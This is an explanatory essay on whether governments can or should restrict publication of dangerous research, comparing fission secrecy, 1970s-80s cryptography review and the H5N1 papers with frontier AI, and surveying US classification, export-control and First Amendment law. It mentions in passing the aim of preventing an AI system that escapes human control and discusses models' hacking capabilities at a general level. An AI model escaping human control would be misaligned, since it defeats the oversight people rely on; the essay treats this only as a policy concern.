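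After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, while Americans continued to publish. Szilard pressed the US government's new uranium committee to act. In April 1940 an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had by then raised the idea at the National Research Council, an advisory body of scientists, and he became chairman of its subcommittee on uranium. He asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. He circulated the papers to the subcommittee's members, collected their opinions and told the editors the result. He expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so that the authors would receive credit.

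The editors agreed. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier, but felt that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". Szilard's argument had hardly changed since 1939, but his colleagues had since watched the German army defeat France. Six scientists decided what American journals could print about fission, though no law compelled anyone to take part. Weart describes the procedure as free of government participation, although one of the six, Lyman Briggs, was the director of the federal Bureau of Standards.

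Szilard (1940) had already written to the editor of the *Physical Review* to ask for a delay in printing one of his own manuscripts, citing the government's interest in national defence. Some of the withheld work was extremely valuable. Fermi and Herbert Anderson had measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, and their result showed that it could serve as the material a reactor needs to slow neutrons without absorbing them. Louis Turner of Princeton had worked out that a reactor could turn the common form of uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that would itself undergo fission. He had not realised that he was describing the easiest route to a bomb. Two Berkeley scientists published the first step of that route on 15 June 1940 because they had not seen its connection with fission. Both cases suggest that a system relying on authors to recognise their own dangerous papers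 will miss some.

The arrangement was still nominally in force in June 1945, but by then few papers reached the committee because most American physicists had joined the war effort.

The carbon measurement is the best evidence that the secrecy helped. German scientists made their own measurement later in 1940 and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But withholding it helped only because the Germans made a mistake. The secrecy also misled the British, who regarded carbon as an unlikely choice too. Turner's idea gave the Americans less of a lead. Smyth records a British letter of December 1940 that suggested investigating plutonium, about seven months after Turner wrote his paper.

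The halt in publication was also a clue to the weapons work. TIME magazine reported that American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" and that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov searched foreign journals for responses to his work on fission and noticed that the leading American researchers had stopped publishing on the subject. He inferred that they were working on a weapon, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. His letter was not Moscow's only source, so its influence is hard to measure. *Garwin on Strategic Security Challenges to the US* (2017), from the Federation of American Scientists, recounts that Soviet agents and sympathisers had effectively penetrated the American bomb project. The officials who wrote the project's internal history in 1944 nevertheless believed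 that they had stopped the spies. After the war Congress turned nuclear secrecy into law with the Atomic Energy Act.

### Cryptography, 1977 to 1982

In 1975 a researcher with a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds civilian science in the United States, asked whether only the NSA could lawfully fund research on codes. The foundation's lawyers found no basis for such a restriction. Two years later the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) scheduled a symposium that included papers on powerful new methods of encryption. Joseph Meyer, an IEEE member, warned in a letter that the presentations might expose the authors and the institute to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. Meyer, who gave only his home address, was later found to work for the NSA.

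The NSA's director, Admiral B. R. Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress scholarly work and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, recounts that the IEEE went ahead. Faculty advisers presented some of their graduate students' papers to make sure the universities would provide legal backing. The government took no action.

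The government did act against inventors, including George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee who had invented an encryption device. His university applied for a patent in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office told him that it had invoked a 1951 law on secret inventions. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone but federal agents. The office gave no reason or end date and did not say how to appeal.

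Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler they planned to sell. The Patent Office told them the Army was responsible. According to Reason's *Data Privacy*, government files later showed that the Army's reviewer had advised against secrecy and that the NSA was responsible. The engineers took their story to the journal *Science*, which printed it in September 1978. The government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978, after protests and press coverage, and lifted the Seattle order that October, so both lasted less than a year.

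From 1977 the NSF also asked the NSA to comment on proposals for cryptography research, but refused to accept a recommendation against funding that came without reasons. In 1980 Inman objected to proposals by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, saying that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security. He suggested that both men ask the NSA for support instead. The NSF funded them anyway, but Adleman's grant required him to report any results that might need classification and hold them back for up to 60 days while the government reviewed them. Rivest's university, MIT, negotiated different wording. It considered the clause unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

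President Reagan's 1982 order on classified information asked grant holders to protect any result they believed needed classification. Wallerstein interprets this as making the researcher responsible for the initial judgement. The order is an early case of what Ördén and Rustad Markussen call responsibilization.

In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's top lawyer. They considered compulsory review of all cryptography papers but rejected it, partly because they could not clearly assess the need for secrecy without security clearances, which they had not sought. They recommended a voluntary trial. The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when submitting them to journals, and would explain, as far as it could,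 any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors and publishers could ignore the result. Davida, the only member to dissent, feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems.

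By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers in this way. It found national security implications in two of them, and in both cases the agency and the authors settled the matter to everyone's satisfaction. This rate of conflict is low, but it covers only authors who chose to take part, and Wallerstein gives no count of those who did not. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough would slip through, and it expected the risk to grow as companies drew more people into the field.

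Wallerstein gives three reasons why the review arrangement suited cryptography. The field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The reviewing agency used cryptography itself and could judge the papers. Problem papers were also rare. AI research now partly meets the second condition, since the NSA is competent to assess work on hacking. But the AI field is far larger than cryptography was, and reviewing every relevant paper within weeks would require a very different organisation.

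### What the Corson report found

In the early 1980s American officials worried that the Soviet Union was strengthening its military with American science. A panel chaired by Dale Corson examined the problem in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), usually known as the Corson report. The panel agreed that the Soviet Union was obtaining a good deal of American technology and that some of the losses had damaged national security. But it found a strong consensus that universities and open scientific communication accounted for "very little" of the problem.

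The panel looked closely at cases in which the country had lost technology critical to its security, but nobody showed it a documented loss that resulted directly from open scientific communication. It was confident that more significant losses came through legal purchases of equipment, espionage, illegal trade and resale by third countries. It acknowledged that Soviet agents wanted to exploit universities and that published basic research had added to general Soviet scientific knowledge.

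The panel explained part of the result by distinguishing research findings from know-how, the practical steps that turn a principle into a working product. Know-how is hard to pass on in writing, and people learn it by working beside someone who has it, so the panel worried more about long visits to laboratories than about journals. It also thought that Soviet weapons designers were conservative and cut off from their own country's researchers, which slowed their use of new ideas. This part of the finding does not apply well to AI, because a rival company can try a published training method on its own computers, and model weights are a finished product that people can copy without working beside the developers.

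The panel wanted no restrictions on university research unless a technology met four conditions. The technology had to be developing quickly from science to application, and it had to either have direct military uses or be dual-use and involve production techniques. Its transfer had to give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit soon. The United States also had to be the only source of the information, unless the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls. Much AI research plausibly meets the first two conditions, and some of its hacking applications may meet the third. The fourth is hard to meet when a Chinese developer gives away the weights of a model as capable as GLM-5.2, although an unpublished method behind a more advanced American model could still meet it.

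### H5N1 influenza, 2011 to 2013

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for humans. They wanted to know whether the virus could evolve this ability in nature. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

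The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review both manuscripts. In late 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. Its members feared that a person, organisation or government could use the details to cause a pandemic. They called this "an unprecedented recommendation for work in the life sciences" in a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013).

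Epstein's *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025) notes that the board had no legal authority over publication. In December the health department passed the board's advice to the authors and editors as a request, and CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that both journals held the papers back. In January 2012 leading researchers agreed to stop experiments of this type for 60 days. They later extended the pause, which lasted about a year.

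Opinion moved quickly towards publication. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that after a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for the journals to print both papers in full. The authors revised their manuscripts and explained their results further. On 29 and 30 March the board met again in private, reviewed new data on the virus and received a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper, but only after scientific clarifications.

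The majority concluded that the revised papers would not enable anyone to misuse the work in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought the information could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding it would damage international cooperation. The minority thought Fouchier's manuscript would immediately help an attacker but be of little use to the existing surveillance system, which could not detect a highly transmissible strain before it spread. The experts had read the same manuscripts and heard the same briefing, but they disagreed about facts as well as values.

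The board also had a practical reason to change its mind. Its first plan depended on sending the withheld details to scientists and health officials who needed them, and the government had promised to create a way to do this. According to *One Study, Two Paths*, board member Ken Berns said that there was no good international mechanism for this and that "no agency was willing to take it on". In March, the board said such a mechanism was still critically needed.

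Fouchier's own government then required him to get an export licence before publishing. The American debate had taken Dutch officials by surprise, and they saw a licence as the only tool they had, according to a presentation hosted by UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office. They relied on a 2009 European regulation against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and treated sending the paper to *Science* as an export. Fouchier said at first that he was prepared to publish without a licence, as Scudellari reported in *H5N1 Researcher to Defy Dutch Gov't?*. He would have risked up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He eventually applied under protest, and the minister for agriculture and foreign trade granted the licence on 27 April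 2012, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012).

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June. The European Society for Virology's *ESV letter on Gain of function GOF research in Virology* (2015) attributes the gap to the licence. Publication control delayed Kawaoka's paper by about four months and Fouchier's by six, counting from the American request in December.

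Erasmus went to court over the principle and lost in September 2013. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reports the court's view that judges should interpret exceptions to export rules strictly, and that scientists have no right to decide whether their own work counts as basic research. An appeal court annulled the ruling in mid-2015, but only because the lower court should not have heard the case once Erasmus had its licence, which left open the question of who decides what is basic research.

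American officials responded by reviewing research earlier, before it was funded. A March 2012 policy required agencies to assess proposals involving any of 15 dangerous pathogens or toxins. A 2013 framework for H5N1 went further and set seven conditions for a grant, including that the virus could also arise in nature and that the researchers expected to share their results broadly. Epstein traces this approach through several revisions up to 2024, all of which cover only research that the government funds. Private companies pay for most work on the largest AI models, so similar rules for AI would not cover most of that work unless Congress or a regulator extended them.

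### How AI research compares

| | Fission | Cryptography | H5N1 | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable actors | A handful of laboratories | A few dozen researchers | Two known groups, with more likely | A few leading companies, many others behind them |
| Scarce materials | Plutonium and rare forms of uranium and hydrogen | None | Virus samples and secure laboratories | Advanced chips, mostly for training |
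| Independent discovery | Within weeks for neutrons; an error prevented it for carbon | Possible without a laboratory | Two groups at about the same time | Within weeks for some hacking skills |
| Defences | None that publication would have helped | The research itself | Surveillance and vaccines | Repairs to software flaws |

Frontier AI, like fission research in 1939, is developed by only a few groups. Fission had even fewer, and Joliot's refusal to withhold his results still ended the pact. Breit had more success in 1940 because he needed only American journals to cooperate, and nearly all important American physics papers went through one editor, John Tate of the *Physical Review*. AI has no equivalent editor, since researchers post papers online themselves and companies can release a model without asking a journal. An agreement among the leading American developers might hold back their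 most advanced methods for a while, but a capable developer in China or elsewhere could still publish, as Joliot did.

The nuclear comparison is strongest for materials. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, compare chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science, and cite the withheld carbon measurement as an example of scientists' self-restraint. They see nuclear secrecy law as a precedent for classifying AI research, and point out that only nine states have nuclear weapons. But they also say that the foundational science was public and that building a weapon took infrastructure. The shortage of suitable material may therefore explain the bomb's slow spread as well as secrecy does. Training a leading model likewise requires many scarce chips, which gives a government something physical to control. The comparison fails for weights that a developer has already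 released because, unlike plutonium, they can be copied by downloading, and running a copy takes far less computing power than training the original.

AI is closer to the H5N1 case than to the carbon measurement in how easily others can make the same discovery independently. The NSABB pointed out that both virus groups had used well-known techniques and that other laboratories would probably attempt similar experiments. In AI, GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's network attack within weeks. Secrecy helps more when rivals believe that an approach does not work, as the Germans believed of carbon. An AI developer could gain the same advantage by keeping quiet about its success with a method that others had tried and abandoned. It would lose much of that advantage by selling the resulting model, because customers and competitors could test the model and see that something had worked, rather than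 having to infer a secret programme from missing papers as Flerov did.

Publication would not have improved any defence against an atomic bomb, so physicists' silence did little harm to defenders. Cryptography research was more useful to defenders, since Wallerstein observes that businesses needed strong encryption against fraud and foreign sabotage, and that too much secrecy about it could harm national security. Defences against misuse vary within AI. Research on AI hacking resembles both cryptography and H5N1 research in that its details help attackers and defenders alike. Software engineers can often repair a flaw much faster than a health service can prepare for a new virus, which favours delaying publication briefly while giving the details to the people making the repairs.

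In 2012, the NSABB could not find a way to share details selectively. AI developers can share selectively more easily through structured access, but important defenders can still lack access, as CISA did at first with Mythos Preview.

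## Can the US government lawfully stop AI research from being published?

Under present law, the US government would find it hard to stop a private team from publishing a paper on AI. Journals held back fission papers in 1940 and bird flu papers in 2011 on request, but compelling silence requires a legal power. Most of the available powers depend on a tie between the research and the government, such as a grant, a classified contract or a patent application. Export controls do not require such a tie, but they exempt most research intended for publication. The government has more power over model weights that a company keeps private.

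| Power | What triggers it | Whom it binds | How to challenge it | Does it reach privately funded AI work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | An authorised official's decision | Mainly officials and contractors with clearances | Internal appeal, declassification request or lawsuit | Only if the government owns or controls the information |
| Atomic Energy Act | The subject of the information | Everyone | Declassification request, or a defence in court | Only on nuclear weapons and materials |
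| Patent secrecy order | A patent application | The inventor and anyone who knows of the order | Appeal to the Secretary of Commerce | Yes, if someone applies for a patent |
| Grant or contract terms | A signature | The recipient | Negotiation or lawsuit | No, unless the developer accepts such terms |
| Export control | Sending controlled technology abroad or showing it to a foreign person | Anyone who holds the technology | Licence application, or a lawsuit on narrow grounds | Yes, with exclusions for open research |
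| Court injunction | A government lawsuit | The publisher | Appeal | In principle, in extreme cases |

### Classified information and "born secrets"

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the rules for ordinary classification. An authorised official may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced. The information must also concern a subject listed in the order, such as scientific matters related to national security, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do. Officials may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security.

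An official cannot classify a company's training method merely because it is alarming. But when the NSA tests how well a company's model can hack, the agency produces the results and may classify them. The company can still publish its own tests of the same model, unless it has agreed to protect what the agency told it.

People who lawfully hold classified information can challenge its status internally. Anyone else can request a declassification review or sue under the Freedom of Information Act, although judges usually defer to officials on classification. Mark and Scher, who studied how American law could constrain AI, explain that agencies often punish leaks internally rather than prosecute them, because a trial may reveal more secrets.

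The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a stricter category called Restricted Data. The category now covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the nuclear material that goes into them, and on the use of that material to generate energy. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if the government neither paid for it nor knows that it exists. The definition does not cover AI training methods, but it might cover a model's detailed answer about bomb design, because it applies regardless of who or what produced the data.

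In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article titled "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". Its author, Howard Morland, had used public sources and interviews, without access to classified documents. The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop the article. Judge Robert Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial base, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He forbade publication, reasoning that the right to free speech is worth little to people who might be killed as a result.

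The magazine appealed. In September the *Press Connection*, a newspaper in Madison, printed a letter that disclosed much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* ran the article that November. No higher court decided whether the injunction had been lawful, so Warren's ruling does not bind other judges. Mark and Scher describe the case as the only one to directly address the born secret doctrine, which remains the law until Congress or the Supreme Court decides otherwise.

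### Patents, grants and contracts

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which the Patent Office used against George Davida and the Seattle engineers, lets defence agencies inspect patent applications. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order normally lasts a year, but the agency can renew it repeatedly. The inventor may appeal and claim compensation.

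These orders can cover privately funded inventions, as a 1917 statute already did, according to Mark and Scher. But they apply only after someone files for a patent. If a developer keeps its training methods as trade secrets, the patent office has no application to inspect. An order also can't restore secrecy to a method that a researcher has already posted online.

Researchers can also give up some of their freedom to publish by contract. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced such a promise against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without submitting it for the review he had agreed to. Defence contracts commonly require official approval before a contractor releases even unclassified information, with an exception for fundamental research. But in 1991 a federal judge in Washington struck down a clause that required Stanford University to seek permission before publishing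 preliminary results on an artificial heart device.

President Reagan restricted the use of such conditions in September 1985, three years after the Corson report, with National Security Decision Directive 189. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, unlike proprietary research and industrial development. An agency that thinks federally funded fundamental research needs control should classify it. Otherwise, the agency may not restrict how researchers conduct or report the work, except where a statute allows. This rule was meant to protect universities from a vague category of papers that were unclassified but supposedly too sensitive to publish.

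Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, confirmed in 2001 that the directive still applied. But it is a presidential policy, so a president can revoke it without asking Congress. It also makes an exception for statutes, so patent secrecy and export control laws still apply. The directive does not directly protect a university team with no federal money, although the export rules use a similar definition that applies regardless of who funds the research.

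### How export control treats research

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations, the main controls on items with both civilian and military uses. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that these rules define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. A drawing, technical advice or an email can therefore count as an export. Deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

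Two exclusions from the export rules protect most academic work. The first covers most published technology and software, where "published" means made available to the public without limits on passing it on. Posting a paper on an open website counts, as does submitting a manuscript to a journal. The Dutch government was stricter with Fouchier and treated his submission to *Science* as an export.

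The fundamental research exclusion covers unpublished results that researchers intend to publish, provided they have not accepted restrictions on publication for commercial or national security reasons. A sponsor may check a draft for patentable inventions or its own confidential data, but a general power to veto publication would end the protection. Company laboratories can also use the exclusion if they intend to publish. Universities still need licences to export controlled technology that they do not intend to publish, so Mark and Scher overstate the difference when they write in a footnote that the Atomic Energy Act applies to academics, unlike the export rules.

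BIS has made exceptions to these exclusions, so some encryption software and certain computer files for 3D-printing guns remain controlled after publication. BIS could try to add a similar exception for AI training code by changing its own regulations, though authors could then challenge it under the First Amendment.

A researcher can make an export without sending anything abroad. If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to a colleague who is in the country on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's home country, known as a "deemed export." The rule does not apply to colleagues who are permanent residents or have asylum. At an AI company with many foreign engineers, the rule can limit who may work on a project.

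BIS normally imposes new licence requirements by publishing a rule. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a licence for a particular item, without first inviting public comment. It has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, and the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says their growing use makes the rules more volatile. Rozenshtein thinks the June 2026 directive to Anthropic probably relied on this power, although the government had not published its legal basis.

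A company that receives such a letter can apply for a licence or negotiate. Suing is difficult because Congress exempted most decisions under the export control statute from the usual judicial review of agency action. A challenger can still argue that BIS exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution. Customers may also sue. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access to Anthropic's models, sued in June, according to HSF Kramer.

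### Weights, outputs and remote use

A control on an AI model could apply to its weights, its output, or any use of it. Rozenshtein considers weights the easiest to fit into export law because a company can send or show them to someone. But a control on the weights alone would mainly affect the developer's own foreign employees, possibly including those best able to fix a security problem. It would not affect customers who use the model over the internet.

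A model's output might be an export of technology if it explained to a foreign reader how to build or use a hacking tool, since some hacking tools are controlled items and "technology" includes information necessary to use controlled items. Rozenshtein finds this arguable. The argument would justify blocking dangerous answers more easily than barring foreigners from the whole model, since most of what they ask for is harmless. To justify a complete ban, the government would need evidence that the developer's filters do not work.

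A control on all remote use has the weakest basis in existing law. BIS had long advised that selling computing power over the internet is not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would change this, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the bill would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled items and punish violations. The Senate had not passed it by mid-November, and the bill will lapse if the Senate does not do so before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

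The government briefly had a rule written for model weights. On 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued a framework that controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) describes a licence requirement for every destination, with BIS expecting to refuse most applications for countries outside a favoured list. Foreign-made weights could also need an American licence if a developer had trained them on certain American-controlled chips.

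The framework exempted weights that anyone could download. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computing power than the most powerful open one, so each larger open release would have narrowed the control. When BIS issued the rule, it did not think any existing model met the criteria for control. The rule also indirectly covered some remote use. According to Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025), BIS would have presumed that certain cloud computing services resulted in an illegal export of a controlled model. Without that presumption, a Chinese customer could have rented American chips to train one.

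The rule ended gradually, although Rozenshtein writes that President Trump rescinded it immediately on returning to office. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that BIS announced shortly before that date that it would not enforce the rule and planned to withdraw it. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until BIS removed it through a new rule on remote access to chips, which BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* dates to 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) confirms that the removal included the entry on model weights. At the time of the June directive to Anthropic, the regulations therefore still contained a control on weights that the government had said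 it would not enforce.

The November rule restricts access to computing power, but not papers or published code. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know the data centre gives Chinese companies, or companies from other arms-embargoed countries, more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) estimates the threshold at about 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so it does not apply when a Chinese company rents chips there or queries a model running there. It could still affect who can use a model abroad. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns exporters about data centre customers who then provide AI models to companies in embargoed countries.

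BIS claims that earlier rules have restricted some of this rented computing since 2023. WilmerHale questions whether the agency has authority for all of the new rule, because it had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act. The same doubt would apply, probably more strongly, to a blanket control on remote use of AI models, which the November rule does not include.

### What the First Amendment protects

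American courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, or advance bans on publication. In 1971 the government tried to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Mark and Scher treat his phrase as the test for any prior restraint, although it comes from a concurring opinion. The Court as a whole also required the government to meet a heavy burden.

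A licensing system can be a prior restraint too, even if officials grant most applications. Courts may accept one if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and if the government has to justify each refusal. The export system fits these conditions poorly because it gives officials wide discretion and limits review. In the 1990s two academics challenged the encryption rules on these grounds.

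Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, the version that programmers read and write. The government told him he needed a licence. He sued, and in 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in California ruled that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The panel did not extend its ruling to object code, the version that machines run. The full court then withdrew the decision to rehear the case, but the government loosened its encryption rules before the rehearing took place. The ruling is therefore not binding, although lawyers still cite its reasoning.

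Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. A rule that targets what a program does rather than the ideas it expresses may have to pass only an intermediate test, which requires a substantial connection to an important public interest. Mark and Scher point out that courts have since upheld several software restrictions on similar grounds, including in a prosecution for exporting nuclear simulation software.

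Mark and Scher conclude from these cases that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write, read and teach, but not model weights. Nobody discusses a trillion parameters one by one, and weights serve as instructions to a machine, much as object code does. This is a reasonable prediction, but the courts have not settled it. Researchers who study the insides of models do exchange weights and write about what they find in them, so a judge could see more communication in weights than Mark and Scher expect. A paper describing a training method has much stronger protection because it is ordinary scientific writing, and the government would have to defend any order against it under the strictest test.

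### Classifying AI research on the atomic model

Mark and Scher examine whether Congress could extend nuclear-style secrecy to AI. Under such a law, agencies could classify sensitive methods, including ones that private researchers discover, and those researchers could publish their findings only after the government declassified them. Anyone who published without permission would face penalties like those for leaking other secrets. A separate licensing system would decide which finished models companies could release. The aim is to keep dangerous methods from criminals and rival governments, and to stop anyone from building an AI system that escapes human control.

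No current law gives a US agency the power to stop AI research from being published. The Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that agencies need clear permission from Congress before deciding questions of major economic or political importance, and in 2024 that judges should no longer defer to an agency's own interpretation of its powers. Mark and Scher reject the Defense Production Act as a substitute because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defence, not to restrict research. They suggest in passing that emergency powers might suffice in a true emergency. The main emergency powers statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, exempts publications and other informational materials, so it would be poorly suited to blocking a paper.

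A new statute would improve the government's position in court. One of Judge Warren's reasons for distinguishing *The Progressive* from the Pentagon Papers was that Congress had specifically authorised injunctions to protect nuclear secrets. His ruling would also help the government because it suggests that a judge may stop an article that merely speeds up a weapons programme. But Mark and Scher concede that the government in that case had direct evidence of what nuclear weapons do, and that no precedent clearly allows a prior restraint to prevent a speculative danger, even an existential one.

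Officials now have better evidence about AI. They could show a judge concrete evidence about hacking from UK AISI's tests of Mythos Preview, but those tests measured a finished model. To stop a paper from being published, the government would need to connect the method it describes to a particular harm, even though a reader would still have to find the computing power, train a model and then misuse it. The government's case would be strongest against a paper containing a working attack on unpatched software that many hospitals use, and weak against a paper on training language models more cheaply.

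Mark and Scher also rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to teach peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without having to prove that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher use the case mainly to defend licences for finished models. It fits research papers less well because the Court stressed that the law left people free to speak independently about the groups and their causes. A scientist who posts a method for everyone to read is closer to an independent speaker than to someone training a terrorist group.

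It would also be hard to decide which AI research to make secret. Data on atomic weapons is a fairly narrow subject, and most scientists can tell they are not working on it, but a better training method may improve a medical model and a hacking model equally. If Congress made such methods secret from birth, a graduate student could break the law by sharing a result whose military use nobody had yet noticed, as Turner did not with plutonium. If agencies decided case by case, they would have to review far more papers than the NSA did in cryptography. A narrower category, such as working exploits against unpatched systems, would have a better chance in court but would leave out the general methods that worry Mark and Scher.

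White House reviewers can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule and another 90 to review the final version, with a public comment period of at least 30 days in between. Approval to collect information from developers can take up to 208 days. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI secrecy and licensing from these procedures because they think AI would advance too quickly for them. The exemption would let the agency act faster, but it would also remove most of researchers' chances to object to the rules before they took effect.

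Even a valid law would be hard to enforce. Mark and Scher acknowledge this, citing Jack Teixeira, who pleaded guilty in 2024 to leaking secret military documents on the chat service Discord. Unlike Teixeira, most AI researchers have no security clearance and have not promised to keep secrets, and many work outside the United States. The injunction against *The Progressive* became useless once a newspaper printed the letter. Still, a secrecy law can have an effect even if it would not survive a court challenge. Mark and Scher note that a label alone restrains nobody until the government enforces it, but a researcher facing possible prison may well stay silent even without an injunction.

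### A university team posts a training method

Suppose five researchers at an American university find a way to train a language model with half the usual computing power. A private foundation paid for the work. One of the five is a Chinese doctoral student on a visa. The group wants to post a paper, their code and the weights of a small demonstration model on a public website.

Officials cannot classify the method, because the government neither owns nor controls it and it does not concern nuclear weapons. The researchers have not applied for a patent, so there is no application to put under a secrecy order. They also have no federal grant, so no grant conditions apply, though they should check whether any of the computers they used came with their own terms.

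Under the export rules, the team's unpublished results count as fundamental research as long as the foundation has no veto over publication, so the Chinese student can work on the project without an export licence. Once the paper, code and weights are freely available online, they count as published. The answer could change if the team had built its method on a company's confidential code, which the fundamental research exclusion would not cover, or if it sent the weights privately to a laboratory abroad and never released them. Even then, a general training method would probably not be on any control list, so the team would need a licence only for embargoed countries or certain barred recipients.

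BIS could send an "is informed" letter, but the team would have a strong argument that the regulations do not apply to its work. The government could instead ask a court for an injunction, but it would have no statute like the Atomic Energy Act to rely on and would struggle to show that cheaper training leads surely and directly to disaster.

An official might telephone the team and ask it to wait. That is lawful if the official only tries to persuade. The Supreme Court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not use threats to make private parties suppress speech. If the researchers accept a restriction on publication for national security reasons, however, their method may no longer count as intended for publication while the restriction lasts. The fundamental research exclusion could then stop protecting it, and they might have to check whether their Chinese colleague needed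 an export licence to keep working on it.

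## When does withholding AI research reduce misuse?

Whether holding back a paper on a training method prevents harm depends on who would have misused the paper, how soon they could have learned the method elsewhere, and whether anyone would have used the paper to build a defence.

The 2018 report on the malicious use of AI brought into the field the question of whether security might sometimes justify delaying publication. At the time, researchers posted much of their work online, often with code, and those who withheld results usually wanted to protect intellectual property. The report suggested studying pre-publication risk assessments, access to models through a central provider, and sharing among trusted organisations. It argued that limits on code were unlikely to succeed by themselves, because some researchers would not comply and well-resourced attackers could turn to espionage. A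 mix of better security, responsible disclosure and warnings to policymakers, it said, had a better chance of restraining less capable attackers.

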